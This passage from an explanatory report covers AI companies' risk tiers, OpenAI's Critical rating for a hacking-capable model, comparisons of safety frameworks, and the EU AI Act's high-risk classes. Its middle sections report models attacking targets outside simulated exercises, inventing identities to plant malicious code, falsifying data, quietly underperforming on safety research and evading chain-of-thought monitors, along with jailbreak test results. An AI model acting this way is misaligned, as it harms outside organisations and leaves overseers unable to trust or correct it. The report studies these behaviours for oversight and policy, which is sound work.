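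OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer. On 28 August it restarted a large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI says the runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so the delay probably affected those versions more than the model it released on 3 September. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when OpenAI confirmed the rating.

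OpenAI did not completely halt Astra's development, and whether its framework required it to depends on when Astra became Critical. In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had crossed that threshold. By the same reasoning, Astra would have been Critical from 7 August, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until it had specified the safeguards. Instead, the company gathered evidence for another 25 days before assigning the tier. By then it had the safeguards, so its promise to halt no longer applied.

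This matters less than it might seem, because the framework requires OpenAI to specify safeguards, which is much quicker than building them. The August announcement already listed new controls, and OpenAI could have argued that the list was enough to let development continue. A company could satisfy the promise within days by writing its new standard quickly, even though the promise sounds like the strictest rule in the framework.

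### What the tier caused and what the incident caused

OpenAI's own account allows a rough division.

| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopped certain large-scale training for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| Isolated training and testing more strictly from outside networks | The incident, then the possible Critical rating |
| Paused internal work with Astra that fell short of the new requirements | The possible Critical rating |
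| Monitored all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests | The possible Critical rating, probably with lessons from the incident |
| Held back a large training run until 28 August | Probably both |
| Monitored customers' agents for unauthorised actions, and limited advanced hacking functions further | Mainly the Critical rating |

OpenAI has reason to credit its own rules for the new protections rather than an embarrassing accident. But its treatment of two other models suggests that the accident was not the only cause. On 22 September OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are cheaper than Astra, and rated both High in cybersecurity. It gave them the safeguards it had already used for the GPT-5.6 models and kept the most expensive new protections for Astra, the model in the top tier. If the accident alone had led to the new protections, OpenAI would probably have applied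 them to every new model rated High.

The comparison is imperfect because the two cheaper models are also less capable, and OpenAI might have protected them less anyway. It is still better evidence than most cases offer, because the same company released all three models within three weeks.

With the August controls, OpenAI also gave its critics much of what they had asked for in February, when the company argued that it did not need protection against misalignment inside its own systems. In the system card, OpenAI accepts that Astra's hacking skills and ability to act autonomously require safeguards "even for internal deployment". The new monitoring also covers tests, and OpenAI's models had escaped during a test in July. Monitors read the model's reasoning and can alert staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model and required a new version to pass alignment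 tests before employees could use it.

### What a refusal rate of 91.5% means

OpenAI designed its safeguards to address both people misusing Astra and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. To prevent misuse, it trained the model to refuse forbidden requests and added separate AI monitors to block dangerous answers. Accounts that seem risky get a stricter version that also refuses many requests that could be used for either defense or attack.

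The figure OpenAI publicised most was the refusal rate in its test of jailbreaks on hacking requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, so the share of successful attacks fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. The difference is too large to be sampling error, since the system card gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra.

The comparison makes the older model look worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI had AI attackers write prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To test whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data. The other half may have resembled attacks Astra had been trained to resist.

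The test also leaves out two things that matter for residual risk, and they point in opposite directions. OpenAI ran it on the model alone, without the monitors that protect the public version, so the complete system should block more than 91.5%. But the prompts were fixed, while a real attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, then

chance of at least one success in 20 attempts = 1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%

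Real attempts aren't independent, and each of 20 attempts by the same person gives OpenAI another chance to notice them. But a refusal rate measures only one layer of protection, and OpenAI published no estimate of how often Astra's whole system would fail or how much harm would follow.

Tests of the complete system are more useful. Four private firms tried to find jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden help without making the model much less capable, and none succeeded. OpenAI gave them more information than a customer would have, such as which layer had blocked a request. Testers found six universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, so this looks like progress, though OpenAI may have counted jailbreaks differently. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got help with writing attacks. OpenAI says it has put countermeasures in place and is still testing them.

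### Limits on the hacking functions

The tier also changed what customers could buy. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version handled defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked it from creating attacks. OpenAI first gave full use of the model's security skills to a small group of testers. It planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for organisations and individuals whose identity it has checked.

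Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a sample attack that proves a flaw is real with standard access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even approved users face limits. In a separate test of more advanced hacking, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests.

These numbers show that the restriction works on ordinary requests, which are most of what a casual attacker would try. They also show that the risk shifts to account theft, since a stolen Daybreak Blue account would be valuable. OpenAI includes compromised accounts among the threats it plans for and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security.

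OpenAI then widened access. WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026) reported on 8 September that the standard version was reaching ChatGPT users. On 5 November OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws, and invited defenders to apply for access through Daybreak. Opening access gradually gives defenders a head start, as Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview did in April.

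### The UK institute's test before release

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

Pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, were less reassuring. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the developers to accept the code. Such supply-chain attacks are dangerous because other organisations may install the compromised software.

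Astra's supply-chain attacks took place in a simulation where other AI models played the part of the internet, and the AI Security Institute had turned off the classifiers that would normally try to block such attacks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives a higher rate than the system card, possibly because the two figures cover different sets of runs.

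OpenAI's test and the institute's therefore rank the two models in opposite orders. OpenAI built its test around an incident it was trying not to repeat, whereas the institute's scenario was new. A model can learn to avoid one kind of misbehaviour without becoming more careful in general. But Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much that affected its behaviour. Astra also attacked outside targets far less often when the exercise explicitly ruled out internet access, doing so in only 2 of 500 runs.

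Apollo Research also tested Astra, with similarly inconclusive results. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of all runs that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

### A weaker view of the model's reasoning

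Monitoring matters more if OpenAI cannot be sure how Astra will behave, but Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledges that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When researchers told models to follow an odd rule in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, with reasoning of about the same length.

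OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without its monitors noticing, but only when researchers told it to. The company considered this acceptable because Astra broke safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. It also warned that the monitor for customers' agents runs at the same time as the agents, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

In November OpenAI reported that Astra had also been doing worse work without any such instruction. Kovacs (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model quietly underperformed on safety research and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. In earlier tests, the UK institute had found no sabotage of safety research and very few refusals.

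Poor work on a research task is far less serious than an attack on another company, and monitors that miss poor work might still catch an attack. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be visible even without access to the model's reasoning. But the company had relied on monitoring as a backup in case alignment training failed. In this case, the training failed in a small way and the monitoring mostly failed too.

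### The December test

On 1 December the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results, including those for a newer version that OpenAI had also rated Critical.

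| Model | OpenAI's cyber tier | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results also suggest that the High and Critical tiers reflect a real difference between models, since both Critical models succeeded every time and the High model always failed.

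The test had several limitations. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on.

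Both of the institute's published tests therefore measured what Astra can do, or is inclined to do, with at least some of its protection removed. That is the right way to check a tier based on inherent risk, but it provides little independent evidence about residual risk. For that, the public relies mainly on OpenAI and the firms that tested its safeguards. The December results make those safeguards more important, because anyone who got round them could use Astra to break into a fairly secure network for a few hundred dollars.

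### Whether the tier did its job

OpenAI presents the episode as its framework working as intended. The possible rating led it to pause work, delay parts of the release and build protections that cost it money and inconvenienced customers. It expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Sol differently, which supports this account, as does the fact that it could have applied the label alone with far less expense and disruption.

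*OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reflects the opposite reaction, and its headline continues with "releases it anyway". That reaction is understandable because OpenAI released the model two days after rating it. But OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards for at least 25 days before it assigned the tier. A longer gap between the rating and the release would not by itself have made the model safer.

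A better objection is that OpenAI wrote the standard for Critical safeguards, decided when the model had reached that tier, and judged from an internal report that its own protections were sufficient. It published a summary of that report, leaving out details that might help attackers. Outsiders can see that the safeguards exist and stop many attacks, but not how much remaining risk OpenAI was prepared to accept.

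The short gap did limit outside scrutiny. OpenAI published the system card on the day of the release, so most experts saw the detailed evidence only when customers were getting the model. Six days later, OpenAI revised the card to explain more fully that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model reliable. The UK institute published its report on the simulated attacks on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release. OpenAI had known the main findings beforehand and included them in the system card, but nobody outside the company had the time or the authority to argue that they were a reason to wait.

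## What comparisons of company frameworks find

The last four episodes involved only Anthropic and OpenAI. Their frameworks scored highest when researchers graded all twelve published ones, and most of the other companies promise less.

### Grades for twelve frameworks

For the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored better than phrases such as "may consider".

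Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers chose a demanding standard, but much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what others already do. A company that copied its peers' best answer to each criterion would score 54%.

The median score was 17% for analysing risks, which includes setting thresholds, and 21% for treating them, which covers the safeguards. These scores give no sign that companies describe their thresholds with more care than their safeguards, though the comparison is imperfect because the first score also covers targets for how well safeguards should work.

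Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company with excellent protection but vague promises would score badly. Specific promises can also come with weak protection. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had committed to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report. Grok 4 also exceeded the specific capability thresholds for hacking in xAI's draft framework. In August, xAI published the final framework without the draft's capability thresholds. xAI broke no rule in the final version, but anyone who had relied on the draft would have expected stronger safeguards.

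The ranking also depends on what the graders count. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six areas and covers much more than frameworks. It rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its written commitments are more explicit. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third.

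### From threshold to safeguard

The scores on individual criteria bear more directly on substitution.

| What a framework should contain | Best score | Companies with that score |
|---|---|---|
| Precise safeguards against misuse for each capability level | 50% | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Evidence that these safeguards would be good enough | 25% | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
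| A check of these safeguards by outsiders | 25% | G42, OpenAI |
| A numerical target for them, such as a limit on successful jailbreaks | 10% or less | – |
| A clear policy to halt if safeguards fall short | 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports | 0% | – |

Even the four companies in the first row left gaps. OpenAI lists "potential" safeguards, and Google DeepMind lists measures that it "may" use. Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and xAI mention filters or monitoring but don't specify which safeguards each capability level requires, so if one of their models crossed a threshold, an outsider could not ask why a particular safeguard was missing.

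Companies are more specific about protecting model weights. Amazon devotes nearly three pages to this and names its encryption standards. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security staff can borrow established methods from ordinary cybersecurity, but that no similarly established methods exist for preventing the misuse of AI models.

The row on numerical targets is the most surprising, because companies already measure how well their safeguards work. Anthropic has published the share of attacks that its classifiers blocked, and OpenAI has published how often Astra refused jailbreak attempts. But neither framework sets a minimum rate for release in advance, so publishing these results doesn't commit either company to reaching a particular rate.

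*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Those counts include some weak promises. xAI says it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Meta's rule applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so it might not apply once a competitor had an equally dangerous model. Anthropic was counted partly for a promise to pause that it dropped in February 2026. California can now fine companies under SB 53 for breaking their own frameworks, but it has little to enforce against a company that wrote only that it "may" act.

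### How companies kept earlier promises

The best evidence on whether companies keep voluntary promises comes from an older set of eight commitments, which sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models, protecting their weights and marking AI-generated content.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. The companies met 53% of the indicators on average, with OpenAI meeting 83% and Apple 13%. On the three indicators for protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

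A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, they had not promised to publish proof. Some of the sixteen companies hardly develop models. The true record on security is therefore probably better than 17%, but the public cannot tell whether a company that publishes no evidence is protecting its model weights.

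A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cited the study as a reason for caution about voluntary frameworks. The study is a fair warning about promises in general, but it is weaker evidence about tiers. The White House commitments had no tiers, so tiers cannot have caused any neglect of weight security under them.

### Google DeepMind's critical levels and alerts

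Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scored 20% for an earlier version of its framework. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, sets out five "critical capability levels". A model reaches one when it could, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm, so these levels rate inherent risk.

| Danger | A model reaches the critical level if it | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
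| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
| Manipulation | Substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result | 2+ |
| Faster AI research | Has helped to speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates | 3 |
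| Automated AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND. Google DeepMind added "2+", which is level 2 with extra protection against employees and well-resourced criminals. Version 3.1 of its framework also introduced "tracked" levels for less severe dangers, including one for models that might evade basic oversight.

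The company develops safeguards against misuse, tests them and estimates the residual risk. It has no fixed list of safeguards. For a model at a critical level, it also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. It may release the model widely only after an internal body has accepted the residual risk. This order is sensible because the decision comes before the release and depends on how well the model is protected. However, the framework does not identify the internal body or specify how much risk it may accept.

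The security levels are recommendations, and the company allows itself exceptions. It may accept weaker security if it or others secure similar models to the same level, or if it decides that publishing the weights would do more good than harm. It recommends level 4 for fully automated research but emphasises that the whole industry would have to adopt it.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels. An alert warns that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Staff then examine the model and draw up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. If they judge the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. A threshold that triggers alerts too early does need adjusting, but this rule also lets the company respond to a warning by changing what triggers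 the next one.

### A model that set off an alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, was the first Google model to reach the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, also reached it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the results of the assessment, which used version 3.0 of the framework. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tests and none of the 13 in a newer set. Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level, and released it.

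One set had become almost too easy for the model and the other was still too hard, so the results show only that its ability lay somewhere between the two.

Google's response was to "continue to deploy mitigations", which it believed would substantially reduce the risk. Google already had these safeguards in place when the alert required them, so it is hard to credit the alert with any new protection.

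The weapons threshold provides better evidence. When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but further analysis convinced it that the model was below that level. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because of such doubts about biological weapons.

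Google later revised its method to focus on the harm that a model would add in the real world. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for weapons, although it did better than Deep Think on some biology questions. The assessment also drew on preliminary results from a laboratory trial with an older Gemini model, and Google kept its safeguards as a precaution. Both facts make it less likely that Google changed the method to get a more convenient answer, and keeping the safeguards meant that the lower rating did not replace protection.

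Stelling and colleagues are more critical of how the framework itself changed. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubled pace from its threshold for faster AI research. It merged two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one without any. It also changed "will" to "may" in its statement about updating safety cases after release. The company did not clearly justify these changes. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for the three misuse dangers but did not restore the numbers.

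In September 2026, Google first restricted Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*), much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research as a whole. A month later, Anthropic declared its own research threshold met. In late October, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced a stronger model and advertised its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities, which Google's framework also treats as a danger.

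### Whether thresholds deserve confidence

The Frontier Model Forum defends thresholds mainly as a way to get defences ready in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that existing frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. A company that publishes a threshold with a matching safeguard suggests that it knows where the danger begins and how much protection is enough.

The grades support that objection. No company scored above 50% for explaining in advance why its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable at a given threshold, and half scored 10% or less. But the Forum's argument does not depend on companies knowing this in advance. In 2025, three companies strengthened their safeguards because they were unsure what their models could do. The thresholds gave them a reason to act but did not show whether the stronger safeguards were enough.

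Researchers have proposed several ways to close that gap.

### Numerical risk limits

Stelling and colleagues want each company to state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. OpenAI defines severe harm but does not say what probability of it the company will accept. A stated limit would make it obvious when a company relaxed its standards.

Nobody can estimate some of these risks well enough to know whether a company is within its limit. Google considers its own estimates of harm from weapons assistance highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, and it did not try to quantify the risks from automated research. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too limited.

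Limits on how often safeguards fail would be easier to check. A company could promise, for example, not to release a High model if more than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeeded. It could still meet that limit by testing only weak attacks, so somebody else would have to choose the attacks. Like Astra's refusal rate, the figure would not be a risk estimate.

### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. For an AI model, the argument might be that it is unable to cause a given harm, that controls would stop it, or that it would not try. Safety cases directly address the concern that risk tiers replace the work of reducing risks, because rating a model High does not show that it is safe to release. Anthropic's Risk Reports serve a similar purpose.

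The value of a safety case depends on the people who judge it, and usually the company that writes it also approves it. Bengio and colleagues report that few developers have adopted safety cases consistently and that experts disagree about whether they suit general-purpose AI. Even leading companies often have no system for checking their safety documents against actual incidents.

Another weakness of Google DeepMind's framework is that it lets the company justify a release partly by pointing to another company's public model that is equally capable and less well protected. One more such model may add little risk, but if every company reasons this way, the total risk can keep growing even though each safety case succeeds.

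### A shared threshold for hacking

Common thresholds would make it harder for companies to justify weak rules by pointing at each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among the Forum's members on core cyber thresholds. As of July, the published frameworks did not yet reflect this consensus. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's critical level describe roughly the same danger, but Anthropic, also a member, had no cyber threshold. No other company had an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

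Similar wording can also hide disagreement. All three companies have a threshold for helping relatively unskilled people make known biological weapons. But Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model crossed its version. It added that "many models already" crossed its higher threshold, for new weapons, if the wording was read literally.

Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a measurable minimum threshold. A model would need stronger safeguards if it could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network within a fixed computing budget.

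| Model | Complete attacks | Company's own cyber tier | Proposed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None exists | Not reached |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 of 10 | High, as a precaution | Not reached |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | High | Reached |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | None exists | Reached |

The proposal uses the last two models to show why a shared rule matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex triggered a formal response, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the test and triggered none. Anthropic still held Mythos Preview back, so the public had a safeguard but no promise of one. GPT-5.3-Codex supports the proposal less well, because OpenAI protected that model out of uncertainty, which the shared minimum would not have required.

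The statistical rule also needs work. To stop one lucky run from deciding the matter, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough. For one success in ten trials, the lower end of the 95% interval is

1 − 0.975^(1/10) ≈ 0.0025

or a quarter of one per cent. The rule therefore amounts to asking whether the model ever succeeds, and the answer depends on how often testers try. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten trials and a 92% chance in fifty. The researchers do want the number of trials fixed in advance, which would at least stop companies from choosing a convenient one.

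They also estimate how much harm such a model could do, using the formula

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

One estimate starts from about $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Ordinary public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year, according to the estimate. To bring the added damage below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

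These figures are illustrative, as the researchers chose many of the inputs themselves. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing and other routine crime, where defenders can use AI too, but the main estimate leaves out that defence. The researchers also compare a yearly total with a $1 billion limit that California's law applies to single incidents. The proposed threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. The 1.5% target is useful because it addresses how much protection a safeguard must provide, which most company thresholds leave open.

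Companies may resist a common rule even if they agree with it. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. This is a reason to apply the same minimum to every developer, which requires an authority to enforce it. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that no such authority exists for a shared threshold.

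### Outside verification

All of these repairs work better if somebody outside the company can check the result. G42 has promised yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic promised roughly yearly reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Michael Power described this kind of paperwork check.

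Companies answer that they cannot open everything to inspection, because details of their security would help thieves and details of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. This is a good argument against publishing the details, but a much weaker one against showing them to an auditor in confidence. Google already lets independent groups test its models with their own methods. It used their findings for Gemini 3 Pro, but decided for itself what they meant for the model's rating.

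To judge residual risk, an auditor would need more than access to the model. Anterola and colleagues list the missing data, which include how often people with false identities pass customer checks, how often attackers evade monitoring and how often they take over trusted accounts. Companies could start recording all of this now, but it would probably take a law to make them share it with auditors.

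## The EU AI Act's high-risk and systemic-risk classes

Companies write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them, but in the European Union lawmakers set the risk classes, and regulators can fine companies that ignore the duties attached to each class. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains two separate classifications. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing on the law's timetable. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, while a system is a product with a purpose, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The company that develops and sells a system is its provider.

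Since August 2026 the EU has been able to enforce the duties for the most powerful models. It has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

### Four classes of systems

| Class | Examples | What follows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; sexual images of real people without their consent | A ban | 2 February 2025; for the images, 2 December 2026 |
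| High-risk | Screening job applicants; scoring credit; AI safety components in medical devices | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Very little | – |

The classes can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants would have to identify itself as AI and would also be high-risk.

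Lawmakers added the ban on sexual images in July 2026, and it depends on safeguards in a way that the other classes don't. It covers systems built to make such images, as well as any general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them from it and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" protection. The provider of a general image generator can therefore take it out of the prohibited class by installing filters that work, and classifying it requires examining those filters. The high-risk class, by contrast, reflects inherent risk, as most company tiers do, so a hiring program stays high-risk however well its provider protects applicants.

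### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes by which an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the AI is a product covered by certain existing safety laws, such as a medical device or toy, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

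A provider may decide that its own system is exempt even though it appears in Annex III. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm, and it must do one of four limited things:

- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- look for departures from earlier human decisions, without replacing a person's judgement
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make

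A program that sorts job applications by date could qualify for the exemption, but not if it also builds a profile of each applicant, because the exemption never covers profiling.

The provider doesn't need permission to use the exemption. It has to write down its reasoning, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the database entry to reduce costs. One of the two items it removed was a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. The public will be able to see which of the four conditions a provider relied on, but not its reasoning.

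A provider that does not claim the exemption must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data for problems such as bias, keep technical documents and logs, give customers usable instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the system's risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The law thus requires providers to assess the residual risk of every high-risk system, which few company frameworks require as clearly.

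Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, only biometric systems can currently require an assessment by an outside body. In the other seven areas, the provider checks its own system and declares that it complies.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. Less than a month before the first date, the EU adopted the Omnibus, which delayed the Annex III duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

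One of the two main reasons lawmakers gave was that several countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight of the EU's 27 members had told the Commission who their contact point was, although the deadline was August 2025.

The other reason was that the technical standards were late. A standard turns a general duty, such as suitable accuracy, into something a company can test. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it meets the matching duty. In July 2026 lawmakers still cited the "delayed availability of standards". They told the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time but set no deadline for the standards. The new starting dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers postpone the dates a second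 time.

The European Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk was also late. It was due by 2 February 2026, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), but the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

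The Omnibus also changed what counts as high-risk. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. For AI in machinery, most of the duties will now come from the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must amend so that equivalent requirements apply by August 2028.

### A label without its duties

The Omnibus postponed the classification rules along with the duties, so no hiring program is legally high-risk yet. A company that calls its product high-risk is predicting how the law will treat it.

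Someone whose job application was rejected by a program may hear that the EU treats such programs as high-risk and assume that somebody has checked this one. But the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to it, although data protection and equality law still do.

Most of the duties may never apply to some systems. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union's amending law, selling a single unit is enough to qualify. A company that sells one copy of a hiring program on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, though, have to comply by August 2030.

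The delay therefore also expands the exemption, because it can cover every system that companies launch in the extra 16 months. It gives providers a reason to release a product before the deadline and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make it safer. The exemption may end fairly quickly for most systems, since most software changes often, but that depends largely on which changes regulators treat as significant.

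Defenders of the delay reasonably argue that companies can use the time to prepare. The National Law Review warned businesses against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. A company cannot produce years of test records and a quality management system in a week, but it can use the published list of high-risk uses to decide where to start. Enforcing duties before there is an agreed way to test compliance could also produce a lot of paperwork and little protection.

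But companies lost nothing by waiting, and those that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they had to. After one postponement, more companies may wait in the hope of another, although this delay has an end date in law, unlike the one for high-risk medical devices in the United States.

### How practitioners classify their own systems

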